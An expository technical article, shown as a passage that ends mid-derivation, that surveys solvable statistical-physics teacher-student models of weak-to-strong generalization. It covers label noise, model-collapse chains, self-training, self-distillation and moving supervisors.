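# What solvable teacher-student models predict about training stronger models on weaker labels

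## Weak supervision and the method of solvable models

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a machine learning model trained only on a less capable supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than that supervisor. It matters because people train AI systems largely by judging their outputs, and some systems now produce work that few people can judge. Statistical physicists have long studied learning in mathematical models simple enough to solve exactly. In these models, a known rule generates labels, a learner fits them, and a few equations give the learner's error. With an imperfect supervisor between the rule and the learner, the same models predict when the learner will surpass the supervisor, and by how much.

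The usual way to steer a language model is to reward the behaviour that human raters score highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI paper that introduced the term, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of intricate code. Human raters could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. This difficulty already affects what researchers delegate to AI. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) had AI agents work on alignment flaws that public benchmarks can measure, partly because flawed human judgment can miss an agent's errors on tasks without such benchmarks.

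Burns and colleagues studied the problem by analogy, using a small model in place of the human. They train the small model on correct labels, have it label new examples, and train a large model on those labels. The large model might imitate the small one, including its mistakes. But it might already represent the task well from its earlier training, in which case the labels would only need to indicate which task to do, and flawed labels could be enough for that.

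To measure the outcome they train a second copy of the large model on correct labels, as a ceiling, and define the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student trained on its labels 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels 80%. The student has gained 15 of the 20 available points, so PGR is 75%. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when they trained GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. PGR is unstable when the gap is small, because the gap is its denominator. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling of 80%, one point of student accuracy changes PGR by 50 percentage points. Computing PGR also requires correct labels,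 which are unavailable for the tasks that motivate the problem.

### Target, supervisor and student

The word "teacher" has two nearly opposite meanings in this literature. In physics it means the network that generates the correct labels, as in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks* (Lucibello and Malatesta, 2025). In machine learning it often means the weak labeller, as in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026). The claim that no student can beat the teacher is trivially true in the first sense and often false in the second. *Analysis of on-line learning when a moving teacher goes around a true teacher* (Miyoshi and Okada, 2005) has both kinds and calls them the "true teacher" and the "moving teacher".

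To avoid the confusion, this section calls the true rule the *target*, the imperfect model that labels the data the *supervisor*, and the model that learns from those labels the *student*. Supervisor error and student error are each model's expected error against the target, and imitation error is the student's expected error against the supervisor. Training reduces imitation error because the student learns only from the supervisor's labels, but the error of interest is student error. If the student could learn the target perfectly from correct labels, the ceiling error is zero and PGR becomes 1 − (student error / supervisor error).

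The supervisor's mistakes also come in two kinds. Independent errors are drawn afresh for each example, so they average out with more data. Systematic errors recur on similar inputs, so with more data the student only learns them more thoroughly. Burns and colleagues observe that weak models' errors depend on the input and are therefore much harder to deal with than uniform label noise.

### From weight vectors to errors

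Classical learning theory proves upper bounds on error that hold whatever the data. These worst-case bounds do not establish whether the student or the supervisor has the smaller error, since either error may be far below its bound. Comparing them requires the errors themselves, which physicists obtain by assuming a particular data distribution and calculating typical behaviour under it.

In the simplest case, an input is a list of N numbers drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is a vector of N weights, and its response to an input is the weighted sum of the input's components, divided by √N to keep it of order one as N grows. A linear model outputs this response, while a perceptron, the simplest classifier, outputs only its sign, +1 or −1. The supervisor and student are also vectors of N weights, but with different values.

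Two numbers describe how the student relates to the target. The overlap R is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The length l is the student's length divided by the target's length, √N. Physicists call such quantities order parameters because a few of them summarize the many thousands of individual weights.

For linear models the error follows in a few lines. Over random inputs, the responses of target and student are two Gaussian variables with mean 0. Their variances are 1 and l², and their covariance is Rl. Half the mean squared difference between them is therefore

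student error = ½(1 − 2Rl + l²).

The factor of one half is a convention. Miyoshi and Okada add constants for output noise, which drop out when one compares noiseless responses. For a fixed direction, the formula is smallest at l = R. A student with overlap 0.8 has error 0.20 at the target's own length and 0.18 at length 0.8. A student whose direction is imperfect therefore has lower error if its outputs are shrunk. This is the basic reason for a ridge penalty, a term added to the training objective that penalizes large weights.

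For classifiers the length is irrelevant, since only the sign counts, and Lucibello and Malatesta obtain the error by geometry. Only the part of the input that lies in the plane of the two weight vectors affects either label. Within that plane every direction is equally likely, because a Gaussian cloud looks the same from all sides. The target answers +1 on one half of the plane and the student on another half, rotated by the angle θ between the vectors. They disagree in two opposite wedges, each of angle θ, out of a full turn of 2π. The probability of disagreement is θ/π, or

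student error = arccos(R)/π.

Perpendicular vectors give an error rate of 50%, the same as guessing. An overlap of 0.9 gives 14.4%, and 0.99 still gives 4.5%, because near perfect alignment the error falls only as the square root of 1 − R.

The same formulas give the supervisor error and the imitation error from the other two overlaps, and geometry limits how the three errors can combine. If the supervisor is 30° from the target, with an error of 16.7%, and the student is 10° from the supervisor, disagreeing with 5.6% of its labels, then the student is between 20° and 40° from the target. Its error is therefore between 11.1% and 22.2%, so a student that imitates its supervisor well may still do better or worse than the supervisor. Departing from the supervisor in a random direction does not help. In many dimensions, such a departure is almost certainly perpendicular to the direction of the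 target, which puts the student about 31.5° away, with an error of 17.5%, slightly worse than the supervisor. To do better, the student must depart towards the target without having seen the target's labels, and every solvable model of weak-to-strong generalization needs a mechanism that causes this.

By default, a student that can represent everything the supervisor does, sees unlimited data and trains without any restraint becomes an exact copy of the supervisor, including its systematic errors, and has a PGR of 0.

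### Why randomness disappears in many dimensions

At finite N, R and l are random because they depend on which examples the student saw. This randomness shrinks as N grows, because an overlap is a sum of N small contributions whose fluctuations largely cancel. For instance, two unrelated random vectors have an overlap of about ±0.1 in 100 dimensions and ±0.01 in 10,000. As N goes to infinity, the calculations become exact and the order parameters take definite values that don't depend on the particular dataset, which physicists call self-averaging.

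The number of examples has to grow in proportion to N, the number of unknown weights in the target. The student would learn nothing about the target if the number grew more slowly, and would have nothing left to learn if it grew much faster. Theorists therefore fix the number of examples per dimension, α, and calculate the error as a function of α.

Assuming Gaussian inputs is less restrictive than it seems. Lucibello and Malatesta note that in the perceptron calculation, only the mean and variance of the input components matter at large N, if the components are independent. Real data violate this independence, since the pixels in an image depend heavily on one another, as do the words in a sentence. Thériault (2025), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, compares simple models like these to a bridge built from ice cream sticks, which can give a rough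 idea of the physics of a real bridge. The comparison seems fair, and it suggests relying on these models more for the direction and cause of an effect than for its size in a language model.

### Differential equations for a stream of examples

When the student uses each example only once, one can track its order parameters over time. Each update changes the overlap by an amount of order 1/N. Over many updates, the random parts of these changes cancel and the average parts add up. The average change depends on the responses of the target and student, which are Gaussian variables with variances and covariance set by the order parameters. The rate of change of the order parameters therefore depends only on their current values, so they obey a closed set of ordinary differential equations.

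For a linear student that learns directly from a noiseless target, the equations of Miyoshi and Okada have a short solution. If the student starts in a random direction with the target's length, its error starts at 1 and is e^(−η(2−η)α) after α examples per dimension, where η is the learning rate, the size of each correction. At η = 1, three examples per dimension reduce the error to 5% of its initial value. Above η = 2, each correction overshoots so far that the error grows without limit.

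In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) justified this method for two-layer networks by proving a bound on the error of the equations that physicists had derived heuristically in the 1990s. Over any fixed span of training, the true order parameters deviate from the equations' solution by at most a constant divided by √N in expectation. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, a finite number of hidden units and a bounded, smooth activation function (the nonlinear response of each unit). The last condition excludes the popular ReLU, which is unbounded. In simulations with 784 input dimensions, single training runs of networks with bounded, smooth activations closely followed the predicted curves.

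### The replica method for a fixed dataset

A student that trains repeatedly on the same dataset until it fits needs a different analysis, because its weights come to depend on all the examples at once. The physicist Elizabeth Gardner considered every possible student together. Before any examples are given, all vectors on a sphere are candidates. Each labelled example rules out the half of the sphere whose vectors misclassify it. The students that remain after αN examples are those that fit the data, and their typical overlap with the target determines the student error.

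The difficulty lies in averaging the volume of this set over datasets. The volume behaves like a product of many random factors, and the mean of such a product can be wildly unrepresentative. Multiply 100 factors that are each 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance: the mean product is 1, but a typical one is about 0.0000006, because a few enormous and very rare products carry the mean. The logarithm of the volume does not have this problem. It is in effect a sum, and sums concentrate around their average. Unfortunately the average of a logarithm is hard to compute, and the replica method gets round this with an identity. Write Z for the volume and angle brackets for the average over datasets:

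⟨ln Z⟩ = limit, as n → 0, of (⟨Zⁿ⟩ − 1)/n.

For a whole number n, the power Zⁿ describes n copies ("replicas") of the student that learn from the same data, and its average is manageable. Lucibello and Malatesta divide the calculation into four steps. The first is to average over the data, which leaves an expression that involves only the overlaps of the copies with one another and with the target. The second is to introduce those overlaps as order parameters. The third is to find the single set of values that dominates the resulting integral at large N. The fourth is to assume a pattern for the overlaps, the simplest being that all copies are alike, and let n go to 0.

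The last step is not rigorous. The calculation is valid for whole numbers of copies, but it does not guarantee that the formula still holds as n shrinks to zero, or that the assumed pattern is correct. Physicists also exchange the order of the two limits without justification. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026), a current application, calls the method "inherently non-rigorous".

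The replica method nonetheless has a good record. Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved Gardner's formula for the capacity of the perceptron in 2003. *The committee machine* (2018) reports a proof of the replica formula for the best achievable error in single-layer networks and extends the rigorous treatment to a class of two-layer networks. For wider networks, some results still lack a proof. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) assumes that certain quantities are jointly Gaussian. Its authors could not prove this assumption, but they defend it by the close match with simulations. An unproved replica result therefore deserves more trust than a conjecture usually gets, especially where simulations support it.

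### Deterministic equivalents from random matrix theory

When the student minimizes a squared error over its weights, the solution contains the inverse of a large random matrix built from the data or from the network's random features. Random matrix theory gives a non-random formula, called a deterministic equivalent, that the solution's error approaches as the matrix grows.

Oliveira and Paquette apply this to random-feature networks, which have two layers: the first is random and fixed, and only the output weights learn. A function of the input splits into components, much as a sound splits into frequencies, and the random features express some components strongly and others faintly. Let ψ be the strength of a component. A supervisor with m neurons, fitted as well as its width allows, has an error governed by one number ν, which one finds by solving

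sum over all components of ψ/(ψ + ν) = m.

The supervisor misses a share ν/(ψ + ν) of each target component of strength ψ. It captures components much stronger than ν almost entirely and misses almost all of those much weaker, so its limited width acts like a ridge penalty of size ν. For example, if the target has D equally strong components, the equation gives a missing share of 1 − m/D, so a supervisor with a quarter as many neurons as components misses three quarters of the target.

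In the same analysis, a very wide student that starts from zero and stops training on the supervisor's labels at time t has copied a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of each component of the supervisor's function, where ψ is the component's strength in the student's features. At t = 5 it has copied 99% of a component of strength 1 but only 5% of a component of strength 0.01. A student trained to convergence with a ridge penalty λ copies a share ψ/(ψ + λ) instead, which at λ = 0.2 is 83% of the first component and 5% of the second. Both methods limit imitation most in the low-strength components. This helps if the supervisor's errors are mainly in those components, but does harm if much of the target is there too.

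Mathematicians have proved deterministic equivalents for random-feature regression with a single stage of training. Training a student on a supervisor's labels involves two stages, and for this case Oliveira and Paquette assume that the deterministic equivalent describes the real networks, which their simulations support. They therefore prove their results about weak supervision for the deterministic equivalent, not for the networks themselves.

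### From the perceptron to weak supervision

In the late 1980s, Gardner calculated how many arbitrary labels a perceptron can store, and work on learning a rule soon followed. Krogh and Hertz (1990), in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, solved a linear student that imitates a target of the same form. They found an abrupt change at α = 1, where the number of examples equals the number of unknown weights and perfect generalization becomes possible. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, set out a general framework that also covers targets the student cannot represent, and Watkin, Rau and Biehl (1993) reviewed what was by then a substantial field. Saad and Solla (1995) extended the differential equations to two-layer networks with any finite number of hidden units. Such networks spend a long stretch of training on a plateau,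 where each student unit resembles every target unit about equally, before the units specialize and the error drops.

In nearly all of this work, the labels came from the target, sometimes with noise. In 2005, Miyoshi and Okada placed a second learner between the target and the student, and found that the student can outperform this supervisor when the supervisor keeps fluctuating around the target. They were motivated by an analogy with human society, where the teacher a student can observe is often still learning, rather than by the oversight of machines.

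Interest in the older methods revived with deep learning. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) continues Saad and Solla's work for networks whose width grows with the input dimension. Statisticians have also adopted the physicists' limit. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) describe the regime of many samples and many dimensions as a key framework of their field, and list extending it beyond Gaussian data among the open directions. Since the experiments of Burns and colleagues, theorists have applied these methods to weak supervision, mostly in linear and random-feature models, where they can write down the supervisor's error, the student's error and the reason for any difference between them.

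## Labels with independent random errors, over one round and several

The simplest imperfect supervisor gives the opposite of the target's label with probability p < 1/2, independently for each example. A student can average these errors away, so the remaining problem is to calculate how many examples this takes.

### Averaging out flipped labels

The easiest student to analyse uses the Hebb rule, which sets its weight vector to the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Each input's component along the target's direction, y, is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct label is the sign of y, so a correctly labelled example adds |y| to the sum's component along the target, and an example with a flipped label subtracts |y|. The mean of |y| is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, so the average contribution is (1 − 2p)√(2/π). After αN examples, the sum's component along the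 target is αN(1 − 2p)√(2/π).

In each of the other N − 1 directions the label has no connection with the input, so the sum is a random walk of αN steps. Its squared length is about αN in one such direction and about αN² in all of them together. Dividing this by the squared length along the target gives the squared tangent of the angle between student and target, π/(2α(1 − 2p)²). Since cos² = 1/(1 + tan²), the overlap R satisfies

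R² = 1 / (1 + π/(2α(1 − 2p)²)),

and the student error is arccos(R)/π, as for any perceptron. Rae, Sollich and Coolen, in *On-Line Learning with Restricted Training Sets*, solve the training dynamics exactly for a student that keeps revisiting a fixed set of examples, and their solution reduces to this formula after long training without weight decay. In their model a wrong label stays wrong however often the student sees it. The gain comes from combining different examples, and repeating the same ones adds nothing to it.

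Suppose each label is wrong with probability p = 0.2. After one example per dimension, the student's error is 36%, well above the labels' 20%. Its error falls to 20% at α ≈ 8.3 and to about 14% at α = 20. The same student trained on 20 correct labels per dimension would have an error of 8.7%, so the student trained on noisy labels has a PGR of 54% at α = 20.

The flip rate enters the formula only through the product α(1 − 2p)², so random flips have the same effect as a smaller dataset. The number of examples needed for a given error grows as 1/(1 − 2p)² up to p = 0.5, where the labels carry no information. At p = 0.2 the student needs 2.8 times as many examples as it would with correct labels, at p = 0.4 it needs 25 times as many, and at p = 0.45 it needs 100 times as many.

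A student needs fewer examples to surpass a noisier supervisor. With a label error rate of p = 0.4, it becomes more accurate than its labels at about α = 4.1 examples per dimension, but with p = 0.01 it needs about 1,660. The first student has learned far less, because its error at that point is 40% and the second's is 1%. Beating the supervisor is therefore a poor measure of how much a student has learned unless the supervisor's accuracy is also known.

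The Hebb rule is not a particularly good learner when the labels are correct. The review *Neural Networks* notes that the rule approaches the target as the number of examples grows but never fits its training set perfectly. The perceptron algorithm does fit it, and its error falls as 1/α, compared with 1/√α for the Hebb rule. When some labels are flipped, failing to fit the training set becomes useful, because a student that reproduced its training labels would also reproduce the flips.

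One can see the same thing in the imitation error, which Biehl, Riegler and Stechert already distinguished from the student error in 1995, as *On-line learning of non-monotonic rules by simple perceptron* recounts. For random flips the two are related by

imitation error = p + (1 − 2p) × student error.

The student with 14% error thus disagrees with 28% of fresh labels from its supervisor, and a perfect student would still disagree with 20%.

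### Supervisors with equal accuracy

A second supervisor is also wrong on 20% of inputs, but its errors arise because its weight vector lies 36° from the target. As the data grow, a Hebb student, like any consistent learner of the same form, converges to this supervisor, so its error approaches 20% and its PGR approaches 0. With limited data it does slightly worse, because its overlap with the target is cos 36° times its overlap with the supervisor.

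Testing these two students only against new labels from their supervisors would rank them in the wrong order. The student whose supervisor errs at random approaches perfect accuracy but would never agree with more than 80% of the labels, while the student stuck at 20% error would eventually agree with all of them.

Rae and colleagues analyse a third kind of supervisor, which labels each example using the target's weight vector plus fresh Gaussian noise. A supervisor of this kind that mislabels a share q of inputs harms a Hebb student as much as random flips at the lower rate sin²(πq/2), which is 9.5% for q = 0.2. The harm is smaller because noise in the weight vector mostly changes the labels of inputs near the target's decision boundary, where |y| is small and a wrong label barely changes the sum.

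The table compares Hebb students of the three supervisors.

| Why the supervisor is wrong on 20% of inputs | Student error at α = 2 | Student error at α = 20 | Student error with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| It flips labels at random | 31% | 14% | 0% |
| Its weight vector jitters afresh for each example | 26% | 11% | 0% |
| Its weight vector is fixed in a wrong direction | 29% | 22% | 20% |

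Label accuracy alone does not determine the values in any of these columns, or even which supervisor gives the better student. The fixed supervisor does so below about 3.7 examples per dimension, and random flips do above that. With few examples, the fixed supervisor's mistakes harm the student less than random flips do because they lie near the boundary, but more data never removes their effect.

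A trained weak model that always gives its most likely answer resembles the last row more than the first. For such a model, the flip formula is best read as an optimistic limit, since it gives the student error possible with a given amount of label noise if the noise had no pattern.

### Least squares and the peak at α = 1

When the outputs are continuous, a random number added to the label takes the place of a flip. Krogh and Hertz (1992), in *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise*, study a linear student whose labels contain such noise, with variance σ². Below, the error is the mean squared difference between the student's and target's responses, without the conventional factor of one half. The target's weights have a mean square of 1, so a student that always answers 0 has an error of 1.

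A least-squares student fits the noise along with the signal. How much this matters differs between directions in input space. Let a be the amount by which the training inputs vary along some direction (formally, an eigenvalue of their correlation matrix). The fit turns label noise of variance σ² into an error of σ²/a in that direction, since inputs that hardly vary along it say little about its weight. Averaged over all directions, 1/a is 1/(α − 1), which gives

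excess error = σ²/(α − 1), for α > 1.

The supervisor's labels have an error of σ², so the student is more accurate than the labels once α exceeds 2, whatever the noise level. With σ² = 0.2, the student's error is 2.0 at α = 1.1, twice the error of always answering 0. It falls to 0.20 at α = 2 and 0.05 at α = 5.

The peak near α = 1, where the student has just enough examples to determine its weights, comes from the least-explored directions. The eigenvalue range in Krogh and Hertz's 1990 paper puts the smallest a at (√α − 1)². At α = 1.1 this is about 0.0024, and noise in that direction grows 420-fold. Below α = 1, there are fewer examples than weights. A student that starts from zero then fits every noisy label exactly, and its noise term, ασ²/(1 − α), rises towards the same peak as α approaches 1.

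A ridge penalty removes the peak. With a penalty λ, the error in a direction where the target's weight is u becomes (λ²u² + σ²a)/(λ + a)². The first term is the signal that the penalty suppresses, and the second is the noise that remains. The sum is smallest at λ = σ²/u², which does not depend on a. Krogh and Hertz, in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, conclude that the best penalty is the noise variance divided by the mean squared weight, whatever the spectrum of the inputs. For σ² = 0.2 the best penalty is 0.2. It reduces the error from 2.0 to 0.32 at α = 1.1 and from 0.20 to 0.15 at α = 2, but only from 0.050 to 0.047 at α = 5. With this penalty, the student surpasses its labels once α exceeds 1.6.

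The penalty also affects how the error changes during training. In the 1992 paper, an unpenalized student's error falls and then rises as the student overfits the noise. A penalty equal to the noise variance suppresses the rise. Krogh and Hertz also tried a penalty on a network with about 8,400 weights that learned to pronounce English words. The penalty clearly lowered the squared error and, to a somewhat lesser extent, the share of wrong phonemes.

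### Chains in which each student labels for the next

A trained student can supervise another student. Its errors are then not independent, because the label noise it absorbed is part of a fixed weight vector, as with the supervisor in the last row of the table. Repeating the process therefore does not average errors away a second time. Further rounds compound the errors if each round adds noise or loses information. They can clean the labels only if the student also gets information about the target from a source besides the latest labels, such as the arrangement of the inputs or the original data.

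Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, worked out the compounding case exactly. Model collapse is the degradation of models that developers train, generation after generation, on the output of earlier models. In their version a linear model learns from noisy labels of the target, labels fresh inputs with fresh noise, and hands them to the next model, which does the same. Each fit deviates from its own supervisor by σ²/(α − 1) on average. The deviations are independent of one another, so their squares add up, and after m rounds

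excess error = mσ²/(α − 1).

At α = 5 and σ² = 0.2, the first student has an error of 0.05, a quarter of the noise in its labels. After four rounds the student is no more accurate than the original labels, and after twenty it is no better than one that always answers 0. The student loses its advantage over the original labels after α − 1 rounds, whatever the noise level. The case m = 2 matches an earlier finding by Awan and Cai, recounted in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), that fitting a model to purely synthetic data typically doubles the variance of the estimate.

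Giving the last student more data shrinks only the error term from its own fit, so its error cannot fall below the sum of the terms from the m − 1 earlier fits. If each round's amount of data is proportional to its round number, the sum over all rounds becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows only logarithmically. After 100 rounds, the error is then about 5 times that of the first student instead of 100 times, but the rounds together use about 5,000 times as much data as the first round. Dohmatob and colleagues point out that this delays collapse but does not prevent it.

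Without fresh noise, the outcome depends on α. When α is above 1, the least-squares student recovers its supervisor's weights exactly, so every later model is a copy of the first and the error does not change. When α is below 1, each student's training inputs span only part of the input space, and its weights keep a share α of the squared length of its supervisor's weights. If each round uses new inputs, the error approaches that of always predicting 0. With noiseless labels and α = 0.5, it is 0.50 after one round, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. If all the models use the same inputs, those inputs leave out the same directions every time, so the weights shrink only once.

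Unlike the least-squares student, the Hebb student does not copy its supervisor exactly at any finite α, even when the supervisor labels without noise. If α = 20 in every round and 20% of labels are randomly flipped in the first round only, each later round multiplies the overlap with the target by 0.963. The error therefore rises from 14% after the first round to 16% after the second, and by the fourth it is back at 20%, the error rate of the original labels.

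Penalties help in a chain, but a penalty tuned for labels from the target may be far too weak. Dohmatob and colleagues consider inputs whose variance falls off as a power law across directions, which is closer to real data. In this setting, the standard penalty shrinks as the student's dataset grows, so more data can increase the test error when the labels are synthetic. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the corrected penalty is the one that standard theory gives for a dataset as small as the one the labeling model learned from. This seems intuitive, because a million labels from a model that learned from a thousand examples contain no more information about the target than those thousand examples did.

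Keeping the old data has a much larger effect. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares chains that replace the data each round with chains that add each new batch to all the previous ones. Replacement makes the error of linear regression grow linearly, as above. With accumulation the error stays bounded, and for batches that share the same inputs the argument is short. The student in round m fits the average of m batches. Its predecessor already fitted the first m − 1, so the only new influence is the noise in the latest batch, which enters with weight 1/m and adds 1/m² to the squared error. The total is at most

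1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.645

times the error of the first student, however many rounds follow. Accumulation limits the damage, but it does not make any later student better than the first.

Filtering the synthetic data is another possible remedy. In 2024, *Strong Model Collapse* listed several such proposals but found no rigorous study of their effectiveness.

### Self-training on clustered inputs

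The calculations so far draw inputs from a single round Gaussian, so the inputs alone contain no information about the target. Relabelling them can at best preserve what the first student learned. It can do more if the classes form clusters, because unlabelled inputs then contain information about where the boundary should be.

*The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2022) uses the replica method to analyse repeated self-training on two Gaussian clouds, one per class. The target direction runs along the line between their centres. The clouds overlap, so even the best classifier makes mistakes. The first student learns from a small set of correct labels. In every later round, the current student labels a fresh batch of inputs, and the next student fits those labels with a ridge penalty.

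Without a penalty, and with soft labels (the supervisor's graded outputs, not its yes-or-no decisions), the next student is again an exact copy. With a small penalty its direction improves. For squared error one can see why: a penalty shrinks weights least where the inputs vary most, and clustered inputs vary most along the line between the clusters. In each round the useful part of the weight vector therefore shrinks a little more slowly than the rest. If M is the squared overlap with the target direction and t is the penalty times the number of rounds, Takahashi obtains

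M(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/M(0) − 1) e^(−t/τ)), with τ = Δ(α − 1)(Δ + V)/(2V).

Here α is the number of unlabelled examples per dimension in each round, Δ is the variance of each cloud in any direction, and V is 1 for classes of equal size and smaller for unequal ones. In an example with Δ = 0.5625, α = 2 and classes of equal size, the overlap starts at 0.5, which corresponds to an error of 25%. At t = 2 the overlap is 0.98 and the error is 9.5%, compared with 9.1% for the best possible classifier. Reaching t = 2 with a penalty of 0.01 takes 200 rounds and, in total, 400 unlabelled examples per dimension.

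Noise hardly accumulates in this chain, whereas it does over so many rounds in the chain of Dohmatob and colleagues. With a small penalty λ, each round improves the direction by an amount of order λ but adds noise with a variance of order λ². Over the 1/λ or so rounds that the improvement takes, the total gain is substantial, while the total noise variance is only of order λ. The formula requires α > 1, and in Takahashi's numerical results the method performs very poorly when batches are too small. The derivation relies on the replica method and on an expansion in λ that Takahashi does not justify rigorously. Simulations in 8,192 dimensions agree well with the replica equations from which the derivation starts.

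If only a few rounds are available, the student should instead take large steps, train on labels close to a plain yes or no, and discard the examples its supervisor was least confident about. With many rounds, discarding these examples makes little difference. When the classes are equally common, long self-training is nearly as accurate as training on correct labels for all the same inputs.

This result fails when the classes are unequal in size. The penalty keeps shrinking the weights but does not act on the classifier's constant offset, so the offset eventually dominates and the student puts nearly everything into one class, even though the direction of its weights is almost perfect. Takahashi proposes keeping the first student's offset throughout and moving gradually from soft to hard labels to counteract the shrinkage. Together, these remedies bring self-training close to supervised accuracy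 even when one class makes up only 20% of the data. The first remedy assumes that the original labels were good enough to estimate the offset, which is less plausible for a weak supervisor biased towards one answer.

### Self-distillation on the same inputs

In self-distillation, a model trains on its own predictions for inputs it has already seen. Dohmatob and colleagues distinguish this from model collapse because the person training the model has the original labels and controls every stage. Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025) study self-distillation in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*. They randomly flip a share of the labels on points drawn from two Gaussian clouds, fit a linear classifier, replace the labels with its predictions and repeat. They choose the penalties at all stages to minimize the final error.

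In this model, self-distillation helps mainly because the first classifier corrects many of the flipped labels, which gives the second a cleaner training set. A common explanation for the benefits of distillation is that soft labels contain extra information, such as which examples are ambiguous. To isolate this effect, Takanami and colleagues removed the flips, and one round of self-distillation then reduced the error by less than 0.4 percentage points. With flips, the gains were larger, and hard labels achieved most of them except when noise was low or data were scarce.

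How much the repeated stages help depends on the amount of data. With 40% of the labels flipped and at least 10 examples per dimension, the error after three stages nearly equals that of a classifier trained on correct labels. Below about 0.2 examples per dimension, even ten stages hardly help, because the first classifier is too inaccurate to correct the labels. The largest gains come between these two amounts, where the first classifier can correct many labels but still has much to learn from the corrected set.

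After too many stages, the student can do no better than chance. Takanami and colleagues show this for a very strong penalty, under which the fitted weight vector is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its current label, as in the Hebb rule. Each stage then multiplies the weight vector by the correlation matrix of the inputs. Repeating this turns the weight vector towards the direction in which the sample varies most, so the influence of the original labels fades. If α is below Δ², that direction is unrelated to the clusters and the error ends at 50%. In their example, with α = 1, Δ = 1.2 and 30% of labels flipped, the student's alignment with the clusters peaks in the first few stages while the noise in its predictions keeps growing. Stopping at the peak does almost as well as tuning every penalty.

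That peak is harder to find under weak supervision than in the calculation, because Takanami and colleagues, like Takahashi, tune against the true error, and a supervisor's noisy labels can only partly replace it. If the label errors are random flips, agreement with held-out labels still ranks students correctly, by the relation above between imitation error and student error, but if the errors are systematic, this measure favours the student that copies them best.

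Takanami and colleagues also tested their predictions on photographs of cats and dogs with 40% of the labels flipped, training only the last layer of a pretrained image network. With a smaller network that supplied 512 features, one round of self-distillation improved performance by about 5% at intermediate amounts of data and hardly at all with plentiful data. Hard labels again gave much of the benefit. A larger network, which was more accurate to begin with, gained less. They could not test datasets small enough to check the predicted decline.

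## Supervisors that fluctuate around the target, alone and in groups

The supervisors discussed so far made errors that were either new for every example or permanent. A supervisor that is still learning repeats a mistake only for a while, because its weights drift. In 2005 Miyoshi and Okada solved the simplest model of such a supervisor and found that a student can average out the drift by learning slowly. Their later work replaced the moving supervisor with a group of fixed ones, whose differences the student can also average out. In both cases the student's gain depends on how independent the errors are, across time or across the group.

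### A student that follows a moving supervisor

Target, supervisor and student are linear units with weight vectors A, B and J. Each adds fresh Gaussian noise to its output, with variance σ_A², σ_B² and σ_J² respectively. At every step all three receive the same new input x, scaled to length 1. The supervisor corrects its weights towards the target's output, and the student corrects its own towards the supervisor's output:

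B ← B + η_B (target output − supervisor output) x

J ← J + η (supervisor output − student output) x

Both rules are gradient descent on half the squared difference between two outputs. The target is fixed, but the supervisor's weights keep fluctuating because its learning rate η_B is constant. The noise in each new label displaces the weights, while later corrections undo older displacements.

Five order parameters determine all the errors: the lengths l_B and l_J of the supervisor's and student's weight vectors, their overlaps R_B and R_J with the target, and their overlap R_BJ with each other. The equations are simpler in terms of the products r_B = R_B l_B, r_J = R_J l_J and r_BJ = R_BJ l_B l_J, which are the inner products of the weight vectors divided by N.

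To obtain the equation for r_J, take the inner product of the student's update with A. One example changes A·J by η times the difference between the supervisor's and student's outputs, times the target's response to that input. The average product of the supervisor's and target's responses is r_B, that of the student's and target's responses is r_J, and the noise averages to zero. On average, r_J therefore grows by η(r_B − r_J)/N per example. N examples make one unit of α, which gives

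dr_J/dα = η(r_B − r_J), and likewise dr_B/dα = η_B(1 − r_B).

The student's squared length changes for two reasons. The correction may point along or against the existing weights, and it also has a length of its own:

dl_J²/dα = 2η(r_BJ − l_J²) + η²(l_B² + l_J² − 2r_BJ + σ_B² + σ_J²).

The second bracket is the mean squared difference between the two noisy outputs. Each correction, whatever its sign, adds its square to the squared length, so this term does not cancel over many examples. In *Self-averaging and On-line Learning*, Reents and Urbanczik (1998) point out that such terms distinguish the limit of many dimensions from the limit of small steps. They also prove self-averaging under conditions that most models of this kind meet.

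The supervisor's length obeys the same equation with the target in the supervisor's place. The remaining equation is

dr_BJ/dα = η(l_B² − r_BJ) + η_B(r_J − r_BJ) + ηη_B(r_B − r_J − l_B² + r_BJ − σ_B²).

Its last term arises because supervisor and student move along the same input at the same moment.

### The steady state

In their example, Miyoshi and Okada set η_B = 1 and use noise variances of 0.2 for the target, 0.3 for the supervisor and 0.4 for the student. Setting all the derivatives to zero gives r_B = r_J = 1, l_B² = 1.5, r_BJ = 1 − 0.3η and

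l_J² = (2 − 0.4η + 0.6η²) / (2 − η).

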